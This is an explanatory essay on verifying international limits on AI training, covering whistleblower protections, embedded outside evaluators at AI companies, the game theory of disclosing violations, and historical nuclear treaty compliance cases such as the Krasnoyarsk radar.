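An insider who sees only part of the evidence will sometimes be wrong. Ganz and Koch recommend protecting anyone who reasonably believes a report to be true, meaning that a reasonable person with similar expertise in the same circumstances would believe it too. Suppose a cluster operator sees a job use 250 million A100 chip-hours, enough for 10^26 FLOP on the assumptions used earlier, and finds no matching declaration. The operator should have protection even if the job turns out to have been answering customers' questions, but protection should not cover a researcher who knew the declaration existed and left it out of the report. Ganz and Koch would disregard the person's motive for reporting, because employers often defend themselves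 by claiming the employee had a grudge.

European law protects people who go to the press if they have already told an authority and it failed to act in time. It also protects people who go straight to the press if the public faces imminent danger, or if reporting to an authority would probably bring retaliation or no result. Ganz and Koch acknowledge that international best practice protects some public disclosures, but advise American legislators against copying it because it would be unprecedented in the United States. Government employees have a partial precedent in the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling for Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to cut security on flights. An employee of an AI company has no equivalent protection, and would be safer going to the attorney general.

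Even a legally protected employee can lose a great deal by reporting evasion. Ganz and Koch put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, based on self-reported figures, with 44% to 57% of it in shares or similar instruments. A dismissed engineer could therefore lose roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year on top of salary. Ganz and Koch want the law to say explicitly that compensation includes lost shares, and to let foreign employees stay in the country temporarily, since they could lose their visas if dismissed. They also recommend treating any dismissal within 90 days of a report as retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise.

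### Telling a foreign inspectorate

These laws depend on the authority that receives the report wanting to stop the violation. If a government runs or protects the secret project, its own prosecutors are the wrong people to tell.

The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues has an article on "Covered Whistleblowers". The plan relies on insiders to help intelligence agencies and police find undeclared chips and, together with staff interviews, to help enforce a ban on research towards superintelligence. Insiders matter more for the research ban, because a discovery about algorithms might need few chips and produce nothing visible in satellite images.

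In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of verification, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think states could set these up sooner than the monitoring devices in the other three layers, many of which nobody has built or tested. Whistleblowing would be narrow in scope, and a scientist would report a suspected violation privately to a foreign verifier.

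A scientist would need a safe way to report evasion to the verifier, and perhaps asylum and a reward. But the host state could watch the reporting channel, asylum would reveal who had talked, and a large reward would attract people who make up stories.

How well such a programme works depends, as Baker and colleagues put it, on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. If *n* people understand the violation and each independently has a probability *q* of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is:

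1 − (1 − q)^n

If each of 200 people has a 1% chance of reporting the evasion, the chance that at least one does is 87%. A state could reduce that to 18% by dividing the work so that only 20 of them understood what they were building. Threatening all 200 with prison would have the same effect if it cut each person's chance of reporting to 0.1%. Doing both would reduce the overall chance to 2%. These figures assume that people decide independently, but one public arrest could frighten the whole staff at once.

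State secrecy laws make threats to punish informants credible. Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave photographs and details of the country's weapons programme to the *Sunday Times* in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. A treaty could require its members to exempt reports of violations from their secrecy laws. But a government that was already breaking the treaty might also ignore the exemption, or prosecute the informant for something else.

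Interviews can reduce the risk to an employee who talks, who won't stand out if inspectors choose the names and question everyone on a team. Inspectors can ask 20 engineers which cluster each was using in March, then compare the answers with one another and with the logs. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to interview people privately and to take them and their families abroad. Many Iraqi scientists still refused to speak without an official or a tape recorder in the room, presumably because they were afraid. Baker and colleagues suggest that better lie detection might help, but warn that governments could abuse it. They also note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, which would stop a government from keeping its staff away from inspectors.

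False reports are a serious danger. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States presented his claims to the Security Council in 2003. He later admitted that he had made them up. False reports of evasion could outnumber true ones, because violations are probably rare. Suppose 100 of 5,000 data centres are hiding forbidden training runs. Insiders report 30% of the guilty sites, and people wrongly report 1% of the innocent ones, by mistake or on purpose. The inspectorate then receives 30 true reports and 49 false ones, so each report has a 38% chance of being true. If a second, independent person reports the same site, the chance rises to about 95%. But reports from two people coached by the same intelligence service should count as one.

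Partial knowledge is easier to use when every report goes to the same place. A driver who delivered servers, an accountant who paid for the power and a researcher who heard about an unusually large model might each know too little to make an accusation. An inspectorate that received all three reports could combine them and demand an inspection.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator knows some of what an employee knows, but their career doesn't depend on the company. The access Amodei promised such evaluators in September 2026 was a large change from normal practice. That June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish.

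Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these in public without revealing the redacted content. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

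OpenAI followed a month later with shorter, narrower projects by four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the projects.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Assess the company's risks, incidents and practices | Test whether models subvert their developers' controls | Review the company's tests of model alignment |
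| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Main limits on access | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI must join substantive talks with staff it has not approved in advance | Only approved models, documents and researchers |
| Can the company block publication? | No, but it can require narrow redactions | It can request redactions and decline to confirm what staff said | It can keep results about internal-only models from the public |

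OpenAI's project with METR focuses on misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. None of the four projects is meant to check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. An assessor might therefore come across an undeclared training run but would not be assigned to look for one.

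If an OpenAI engineer whom the company had not approved in advance wanted to tell Apollo about such a run, Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also couldn't publish what the engineer said unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents this right to describe its limits publicly as essential to the project. The right lets Apollo warn readers but doesn't give the engineer a confidential way to report.

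American law doesn't fill this gap, because SB 53 doesn't include outside evaluators in its list of protected recipients. OpenAI employees also have reason to be careful, because the company recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. All three have criticised the new terms as a retreat from the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

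OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Some restrictions are reasonable, since a careless assessor could leak valuable research. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can also approve individual members of the assessors' teams, which is harder to justify as a way of protecting secrets.

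METR has a better chance of detecting a hidden run at Anthropic, but it isn't allowed to see model architecture. If that ban covers the number of parameters, METR can't use the formula above and would have to estimate compute from chips and running times, which it may be able to do. In a separate 11-week study of Anthropic, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the company's recent acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR must have seen useful information about compute to rule that out, although a growth trend is easier to establish than the absence of one secret run.

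Publishing the evidence would be harder. Anthropic describes compute and training information as commercially sensitive, so METR might be able to announce that the company had exceeded a limit but not by how much. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged the company had "redacted a lot" of the November study, which made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the missing details could have helped rivals speed up.

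The evaluators also have far more material than they have time to read. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face hack spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

### What bank supervisors can do that evaluators can't

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison makes Anthropic's arrangement look weak. He says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get teams of rotating examiners backed by decades of established procedure, while METR has six people.

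Bank examiners and AI evaluators differ even more in their legal powers. An American bank can't choose its examiners, keep them away from particular employees or refuse to show them its books, whereas an AI company can choose its evaluators and end the arrangement. Bank examiners report to a government agency, which can fine the bank, order it to stop a practice or remove its managers. An AI evaluator that discovers a violation can do little except publish its findings.

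Bank examiners' findings are normally confidential, and even the bank is not allowed to publish them. METR has the right to publish without Anthropic's approval, which is an advantage over the banking model. Secrecy can also hide a supervisor's own failures. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors. The Federal Reserve concluded in its review that its staff had seen many of the problems but had not acted forcefully enough.

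Taking money from the companies they oversee complicates the independence of both bank supervisors and AI evaluators. Banks pay fees that fund some of their supervisors, but they can't take the fees to a more lenient agency without changing their legal status. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

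A law could give evaluators a regulator to report to and preserve their right to publish. An evaluator that found an oversized training run could send the regulator the chip records and the run's exact size in confidence, and tell the public only that the company had exceeded its limit. The company could still ask for redactions in the public version, but the regulator would have the full evidence and the power to act on it.

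## Does publicising a violation strengthen an agreement or weaken it?

A government that has confirmed a violation still has to decide whom to tell. Scholars of international relations have mostly assumed that exposing violations strengthens agreements. The main evidence against that view comes from the history of nuclear weapons, where American officials several times concluded that keeping a violation quiet would protect an agreement better than exposing it.

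### The case for publicity

A party that keeps a burdensome agreement worries that it may be the only one doing so. If a trusted monitor publishes every violation it finds, a year without an announcement gives that party some reassurance that the others are complying too. From the 1980s onwards, the political scientist Robert Keohane and others argued that international institutions help states cooperate partly by providing this kind of information.

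Publicity also helps states punish a violator together. If only one country stops selling chips to a state that trained a forbidden model, that state can buy them elsewhere. A published finding gives every supplier the same facts at the same time and makes it embarrassing for any of them to keep selling. A government that expects this may decide not to cheat.

Research on human rights offers some support for the view that publicising violations strengthens agreements. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018) reports that studies typically find public condemnation pushes governments towards compliance. But this may not hold for arms agreements, because a government that secretly arms itself makes its neighbours less safe, and human rights abuses seldom do.

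### Detection without a response

Publicity achieves little unless other states act on what they learn. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued this in "After Detection, What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961). He had worked on the same question a year earlier in a RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960).

Negotiators at the time were preoccupied with how to detect secret nuclear tests. Iklé pointed out that a government tempted to cheat would also consider how its rivals would respond if they caught it. If it thought it could talk them out of responding, or could tolerate their response, even excellent detection would not deter it.

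Suppose a violator gains *G* if it gets away with cheating and loses *L*, compared with complying, if the others respond. Let *p* be the chance that they detect the violation and *r* the chance that they respond once they have. The threat deters the violator when:

p × r × L > (1 − p × r) × G

If the chance of detection is 90% and a response is certain, a loss of about a ninth of the gain is enough to deter a violation. If the chance of a response is only 30%, the loss has to be 2.7 times the gain. Perfect detection would lower that only to 2.3 times, while doubling the chance of a response to 60% would lower it to less than 0.9 times.

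*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) explains that Iklé also distinguished between two kinds of military response. Restorative measures return the military situation to what it was before the agreement. Iklé summed up a cheater's view of them as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the formula, *L* is zero, so cheating is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of getting away with it. Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than before, but the state that imposes them must spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. By this reasoning, a state that responded to a forbidden training run only by resuming its own would do little to deter the next one.

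Iklé doubted that governments would do more than this. He thought international outrage would fade too quickly to hurt a violator for long, and that economic sanctions would worry cautious governments more than adventurous ones. The injured state might also be unwilling to risk its other policies over a violation that had already happened.

Fred Iklé wanted the public to see evidence of a violation as authoritative and impartial, because democratic governments need public support to impose penalties. Brad Roberts thinks Iklé underestimated how hard this would be. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. It failed to convince many friendly governments, and some concluded that they couldn't trust American evidence. Roberts adds that some governments find it more convenient to dispute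 the evidence than to join in sanctions.

### How exposure can lead others to cheat

Iklé worried that nobody would respond to a violation. Carnegie and Carson worry that other states will respond by breaking the rules themselves, and they describe two ways this can happen.

They call the first the pessimism mechanism. Many people obey a rule partly because they believe that almost everyone else obeys it. Sociologists and economists have found, in settings as different as tax payment and juvenile gangs, that people who can't see violations underestimate how common they are, and that this helps keep people compliant. A state that learns of several violations, even by states that are neither its neighbours nor its enemies, may similarly conclude that others care less about the rule than it had thought, and that breaking it would do less harm to its reputation.

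How much a disclosed violation threatens other states depends on who committed it. A state that learns its rival is building a forbidden weapon may want one for self-defence, and its own violation may then alarm a third state. Acton (2012), in *Transparency and Strategic Stability*, raises a related concern that openness between nuclear powers could in some circumstances set off an arms build-up.

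The pessimism mechanism should be strongest when an agreement is new, because states have little record of compliance to weigh against a single violation. It should also be stronger in a small group, because one cheater among five members suggests that the agreement is failing, while one among 190 is an exception. If everyone already assumes that cheating is common, publishing another case changes little.

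Roberts observes that states far from a violator often take little interest in punishing it. Middle Eastern governments did not much care about restoring North Korea's compliance, and East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq's. The states a violator endangers are the most willing to help punish it, but they also have the best reason to copy it. Publicity can therefore encourage both responses, a conflict that Iklé's account leaves out.

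### The disclosure game

Carnegie and Carson set out their argument as a game between three states. A may be tempted to violate the agreement. E is an enforcer that wants both of the others to comply and has better intelligence than B, which is an ordinary member. The game has five moves:

1. A decides whether to violate. E sees what it does, but B does not.
2. If A violates, chance determines whether E can impose a heavy penalty or only a light one.
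3. E either reveals the violation or conceals it.
4. If E reveals it, A either returns to compliance and escapes the penalty, or persists and pays it.
5. B decides whether to violate, knowing only what E has made public.

Suppose A and B each receive 10 points for each party that complies, including themselves. B would gain 4 points from violating the agreement, plus another 12 if A has violated it too, because B could then defend itself.

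| | B complies | B violates |
|---|---|---|
| A is complying | 20 | 14 |
| A is violating | 10 | 16 |

B prefers to comply if A complies, and to violate the agreement if it knows that A has violated it. B is a reluctant cheater, the kind of state that E can influence by controlling information.

Now suppose A gains 30 points from the violation itself, and the same 12 if both states end up violating. If E exposes the violation and A backs down, both states comply and A gets 20. If A persists, B violates too, and A gets 42 minus the penalty. A therefore persists under a light penalty of 8, which leaves it with 34, but backs down under a heavy penalty of 25, which would leave it with 17.

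E gains 10 points for each state that complies and loses 1 point if it conceals a violation, because it has to keep the secret and risks criticism if the truth comes out.

| What would happen after exposure | E publishes | E conceals |
|---|---|---|
| A backs down, so B complies | 20 | 9 |
| A persists and B copies it | 0 | 9 |
| A persists but B still complies | 10 | 9 |

E should therefore conceal the violation only if exposure would not stop A and would provoke B. Otherwise it should publish. In the last row, where nobody would react, the theory gives E only a weak reason to publish, because concealment has just a small disadvantage.

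The game assumes that E knows how A will respond to exposure, while real officials have to guess. With these payoffs, if B would copy A, E should publish when it thinks A is more than 45% likely to back down. The game also assumes that E can't invent a violation, because B believes only evidence.

### What American records show

To test the prediction, Carnegie and Carson examined how the United States handled other countries' secret nuclear weapons programmes. With three exceptions, they included every programme that was still active after the norm against new nuclear arsenals took hold in the late 1960s and that its government had not revealed through a test or announcement. They left out Iran because its case was still open, Yugoslavia because key American documents remained classified, and Syria because Washington knew no more than other governments did. That left 13 cases in 12 countries,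 counting Iraq twice, before and after 1990.

They used declassified documents where they could to judge whether American officials expected the country to give in, and whether those officials expected other countries to respond by seeking nuclear weapons. They then checked whether the US government had shared what it knew or tried to hide it.

| | Officials expected the country to give in | Officials did not expect it to give in |
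|---|---|---|
| Low risk of others reacting | Published: Algeria, Libya | Published: Argentina, Brazil |
| High risk of others reacting | Published: North Korea, Iraq after 1990, Taiwan, South Korea | Concealed: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990 |

Every case fits the prediction, although Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that the US government had several reasons to stay quiet about Pakistan and that the news about Algeria leaked.

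The documents on Israel show that by 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and that they could not make it give the weapon up. They feared that Egypt and Syria would ask the Soviet Union for nuclear protection, or eventually build weapons of their own. A State Department memorandum predicted that if Israel's capability became known, other technically advanced countries, even far from the region, would be more likely to choose nuclear weapons and less likely to sign the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that July that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". In September, Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, reached an understanding that Israel would neither test nor announce a weapon. The *New York Times* reported on the arsenal the following year, but without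 official confirmation other governments could still treat it as uncertain.

Washington had much more influence over South Korea, which started a weapons programme in the 1970s. American officials threatened to withhold $225 million a year in military aid and made loans for the country's nuclear industry conditional on South Korea ratifying the treaty. They also spoke privately to potential suppliers and authorised leaks to the press. South Korea suspended the programme in December 1976.

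American officials did not think they could stop Brazil, but the only neighbour likely to react was Argentina, which was already discussing nuclear matters with Brazil. The United States went public, and its pressure annoyed both countries so much that they began to cooperate. Exposure can also ruin a settlement. In 1975 Brazil secretly agreed to cancel an order for German reprocessing plants, which can extract plutonium, in return for American arms and security guarantees. Brazil withdrew after the deal leaked to the American press.

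Carnegie and Carson consider three simpler explanations for the pattern, each of which has counterexamples. The United States hid the programmes of India and Iraq, which were not allies, so protecting friends does not explain the pattern. It exposed Brazil and Argentina without expecting either to give in, which does not fit a wish to avoid looking powerless. Iraq was also a member of the treaty, so the United States was not hiding only the programmes of countries outside it.

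These are good answers, but the 13 cases can't support every part of the theory equally. Someone could ignore the risk of a reaction, predict concealment whenever officials thought a country wouldn't give in, and still get 11 of the 13 right. The only evidence that this risk mattered comes from Brazil and Argentina, whose programmes were so closely linked that they are almost a single case.

Carnegie and Carson also define publicity broadly, to include telling another government in private, informing an international organisation and authorising a leak, as well as making a public statement. Much of what the United States did about South Korea would count as confidential reporting under the definitions used here. The evidence therefore compares sharing findings with concealing them, and is much less useful for deciding whether a state that shares its findings should tell the public or only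 an inspectorate.

The documents show what officials feared, but not what publicity would have caused. Egypt, which worried Washington most in 1969, did not build a bomb after the *New York Times* story and ratified the treaty in 1981. The fears may have been exaggerated, or Israel's official silence may have helped, but this case does not show which.

### The cost of a habit of silence

If members of an agreement know that the enforcer sometimes hides violations, they can't take its silence as proof that everyone is complying. Carnegie and Carson accept that this can weaken an agreement over time, and the payoffs above show how.

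When B hears nothing, it has to estimate the chance that A is secretly violating the agreement. With these payoffs, B complies as long as it puts that chance below 50%. Suppose that in 100 situations, A would comply in 70 and violate in 30, and that E can force A to back down in 15 of the 30. E publishes those 15 violations and hides the other 15. B then hears nothing in 85 situations, and A is secretly violating in 15 of them, or about 18%. That is below 50%, so B complies and concealment works.

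Now suppose cheating is more tempting and E has less influence. A violates in 70 of the 100 situations, and E can reverse only 14 of the violations. If E hides the remaining 56, B hears nothing in 86 cases, and A has violated in 65% of them. B would then violate whenever it heard nothing, including in the 30 cases where A had complied.

E would do better here to reveal everything it finds. B would still copy the 56 violations that E couldn't reverse, but it would trust E's silence in the other cases. However, E can't easily make B believe a promise to reveal everything, because once B trusts its silence, E can keep B from reacting to the next violation by hiding it.

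One remedy is to rely on a monitor with less freedom to choose what it reveals. Carnegie and Carson suggest that this may partly explain why states strengthened the IAEA in the 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War, other governments discovered how far Iraq's nuclear programme had advanced, and that the United States had concealed what it knew. An inspectorate that published everything would sometimes set off the reactions that the United States had tried to prevent, but governments would have more reason to believe it when it reported no violations.

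### Protecting sources and methods

A government may want to expose a violation but keep quiet because the evidence would reveal how the government obtained it. Carnegie and Carson call this a disclosure dilemma in their 2020 book, *Secrets in Global Governance*. It arises when publishing the evidence would help prove a violation but would also let others change their behaviour in ways that harm the government.

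During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves. Serbian leaders learned from them what outsiders could see, and were able to send people back to destroy the graves and scatter the evidence. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy published aerial photographs of Soviet missiles. The director of the CIA later warned that the disclosures had damaged US ability to collect intelligence, according to a memorandum quoted in a draft of Carnegie and Carson's book.

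A government can publish its conclusions without the evidence, but other countries may not believe it. In 2019 the United States accused Russia of secret nuclear tests without giving details, and Russia called the charge groundless. The same week, the US military released a video that appeared to show Iranians removing an unexploded mine from a damaged tanker, and even some allies questioned what it proved. Good Authority's *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations* uses the two cases to show how hard it is to be both convincing and discreet.

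Carnegie and Carson propose that governments give their evidence to an international organisation that can keep it secret. Its experts check the evidence, combine it with what they already know and publish only their conclusions. The organisation needs secure storage, limits on which employees can see each document, and penalties for leaks. It also needs a reputation for impartiality, because outsiders have to accept its conclusions without seeing the evidence.

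Suppose a government gains 20 points from proving a violation and loses 50 if it loses its source. Publishing the evidence would lose the source and leave the government 30 points worse off, so it stays silent. If it can prove the violation by sharing the evidence with an inspectorate instead, it loses the source only if the inspectorate leaks. Sharing is then worthwhile as long as the chance of a leak is below 40%. Better security at the inspectorate could therefore persuade the government to share evidence it would otherwise withhold.

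Carnegie and Carson (2019) tested this idea on the IAEA in *The Disclosure Dilemma*. They collected new data on the intelligence states had given the agency and analysed the full set of nuclear proliferation cases. They found that states shared more intelligence after the agency became better at protecting it, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. Their *Replication Data* lists documents from the CIA, the IAEA, the National Security Archive and the Wilson Center.

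The finding about sharing follows closely from the theory. The fall in suspected facilities is harder to interpret. Better intelligence may have deterred governments from building secret facilities or helped inspectors clear innocent sites, but governments may also have become better at hiding what they built. The IAEA gained stronger inspection powers in the 1990s and the Cold War had just ended, and either change could have reduced the number of suspected sites even if governments had not become better at hiding them.

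Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, explains why inspectorates and intelligence agencies need each other. Intelligence agencies can look anywhere and are better at finding the first signs of a secret site. States accept inspectorates as legitimate, so inspectors can go inside and confirm or disprove the suspicion. Acton considers intelligence-sharing essential to verification and thinks it had become more common by 2014, particularly in the IAEA's investigation of Iran.

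Acton stresses that sharing intelligence is risky for the inspectorate as well as for the government that supplies it. An inspectorate that relies on a few governments for its leads may appear to serve them, and would lose the legitimacy its inspectors need to gain access. Carnegie and Carson raise a similar objection to their own solution. A government can pass on evidence about its enemies and withhold evidence about its friends, so that honest inspectors end up examining only one side. Leaks can also serve a government's purposes. When a document about Iran's nuclear work appeared in the press in 2012, the Associated Press said officials from a country critical of Iran had leaked it to strengthen the case against the programme, according to the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2012).

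Carnegie and Carson's two explanations for silence also overlap. In 1978 the US government had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret weapons programme, but did not disclose them. In their 2018 article, Carnegie and Carson treat Pakistan as a case of hiding a violation to stop others from reacting, while in the draft of their book they use the same silence to introduce the problem of sensitive intelligence. Both motives may have played a part. The distinction matters for anyone designing an agreement because a secure inspectorate would help a government that wants to protect a source, but not one that wants to stop the inspectorate from finding out.

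### Two AI powers that watch each other

Some of the theory would carry over to an agreement between the United States and China to limit AI training. A secret training run might give one side a military or economic advantage, so the threat mechanism should apply. The agreement would also be new, with two dominant members, and one serious violation would badly damage confidence in it. Both governments would have intelligence sources to protect. If the United States published an infrared image of a hidden data centre, China could disguise the heat from the next one.

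The biggest difference is that the country that detects the violation would also be the one threatened by it. In the nuclear cases, Washington could hide Israel's weapon from Egypt, the state it threatened. If Washington discovered a forbidden Chinese training run, the threatened state would already know, because Washington would be both E and B in the terms of the game. According to Carnegie and Carson, an enforcer has a reason to conceal a violation if it would rather see one state cheat than two. A rival probably has the opposite preference, since it would otherwise be the only one still keeping the rules.

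With the payoffs above, a state that knows its rival is violating gets 10 points by complying and 16 by violating too. It might therefore say nothing and secretly begin a forbidden training run. Outsiders could not distinguish that silence from silence meant to protect the agreement. In the 2018 game, E never has this temptation because violating is not one of its options.

Keeping a violation secret could still affect how third parties respond. Smaller countries in a coalition might leave if they learned that one of its leaders had cheated. American AI companies bound by a cap on training would be even more likely to react, because they could demand its repeal the same day. A government that believed it could still persuade China to stop might therefore confront Beijing privately without telling its own companies. Washington's dealings with nuclear suppliers over South Korea are a partial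 precedent, although South Korea, unlike China, depended on American protection.

It would also be harder to show that a violator had returned to compliance. Inspectors can watch a state dismantle a reprocessing plant, but a developer that deletes a model may have kept a copy of its weights on a few drives. If B doesn't believe that A has backed down, B may violate anyway. E's payoff from publishing then falls from 20 points to 10, barely more than the 9 it gets from concealment. The case for publicity is strongest when exposure can reverse a violation. An agreement that lets outsiders interrupt a training run before it finishes would therefore preserve more of the benefit of publicity than one that relies on deleting the model afterwards.

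The game's assumption that an enforcer can't make a false accusation is also doubtful here. Each power would have a reason to portray the other as a cheater, perhaps to justify leaving the agreement, and evidence such as an infrared image of a busy data centre could be exaggerated.

An inspectorate could help with that by checking the evidence before anyone published it. But under an arrangement like the draft treaty described earlier, the two main suspects, the United States and China, would also be the leading members. The United States would hesitate to name an informant in a Chinese laboratory if Chinese officials worked in the office that received the name. The inspectorate might need rules barring each country's nationals from seeing evidence about their own country, and both governments would have to trust its staff to follow them.

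## What happened when Washington and Moscow caught each other breaking treaties?

A US-China agreement on AI training might have no inspectorate that both governments accept. The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, never had one. Each country watched the other with its own satellites and, from 1988, its own inspectors. A country that found a violation could complain privately, accuse the other publicly or keep quiet.

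### The private commissions

Either government could first take a suspicion to a joint commission of diplomats and weapons experts. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, set up this body, called the Standing Consultative Commission. Either side could raise questions there about compliance, ambiguous activities or interference with its satellites. Neither could publish the proceedings without the other's consent, but both could still make accusations elsewhere.

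Later treaties had similar bodies. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had a Special Verification Commission, which the parties could convene at any time, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, had a Bilateral Consultative Commission that was supposed to meet at least twice a year.

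The first commission had some success with minor problems. In 1978 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance sent Congress an account of its early work. After American diplomats complained that the Soviets were using an air-defence radar during missile tests, the activity soon stopped. Soviet diplomats complained about large shelters over American missile silos, which could have hidden forbidden work from satellites, and the United States made the shelters smaller. In 1976 Soviet officials admitted, before the Americans raised the matter, that they were behind schedule in dismantling old launchers.

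Both sides were willing to fix these problems. But a government that denied a violation could keep denying it indefinitely, because the commissions had no neutral members and could not rule against anyone.

### What a "material breach" allows

Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a country to end a two-country treaty, or suspend some or all of it, if the other country commits a "material breach." A material breach is either an unjustified rejection of the whole treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. Building a forbidden weapon would probably qualify, but a late report rarely would.

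If one country breaks a treaty with many members, another usually can't end the whole agreement in response. But it can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every member's position. The drafters had disarmament treaties in mind when they wrote this exception, and a coalition's agreement to limit AI training might well fall under it.

Under other articles, a government that wants to suspend or end a treaty normally has to give the other parties three months to object. If it knows about a breach and carries on as if nothing had happened, it may lose the right to use that breach as a reason for leaving. A private complaint helps preserve that right without starting a public dispute.

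The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the convention's rules as customary law. Neither country had to take disputes under these treaties to a court, so each could call the other's conduct a material breach and reject the same charge against itself.

### How the State Department words an accusation

Congress requires an annual public report, written by the State Department, on whether other countries are keeping their arms-control commitments. Small differences in wording show how far the government is prepared to go in accusing a country of breaking them. The examples below come from that report and related statements.

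| Wording | Example | What the government is asserting |
|---|---|---|
| "Concerns" | Chinese activity at a nuclear test site, 2019 | The evidence is worrying but does not establish a violation |
| "Almost certainly" a violation | The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1984 | A violation is very likely, with some doubt remaining |
| "Cannot certify" compliance | New START, 2023 | The government is unable to vouch for the other side |
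| "In violation" | The INF Treaty, 2014 | The other side has broken a specific obligation |
| "Material breach" | The INF Treaty, 2018 | The violation is serious enough to justify suspending or ending the treaty |

The public report often leaves out the evidence, much of which is secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised one edition for this. Readers can therefore see from the wording how confident the government is, but can seldom judge whether that confidence is justified.

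### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. A large radar deep inside the country could also help guide missiles defending the surrounding area, which the treaty was meant to prevent. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border, facing across Siberia.

- **Summer 1983, detection:** An American satellite photographed the building. The story soon reached the American press.
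- **Autumn 1983, private complaint:** American diplomats raised it in the Standing Consultative Commission. Soviet officials replied that the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty permitted.
- **January 1984, public charge:** President Ronald Reagan told Congress that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation. A year later he called it a violation without qualification.
- **October 1985, counter-offer:** Moscow offered to stop construction if the United States stopped modernising its own radars in Greenland and England. Washington refused.
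- **September 1987:** Soviet officials let members of Congress tour the site.
- **August 1988:** A review of the treaty broke up without agreement. American officials said that new nuclear agreements would be "impossible" until the Soviets demolished the radar, and threatened to declare a material breach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.
- **September 1988:** Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev offered to turn the radar into an international space centre.
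- **September 1989:** Gorbachev promised President George H. W. Bush that he would dismantle it without conditions.
- **23 October 1989, admission:** Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an "open violation" of the treaty, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported.
- **May 1990, outcome:** Dismantling had begun, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

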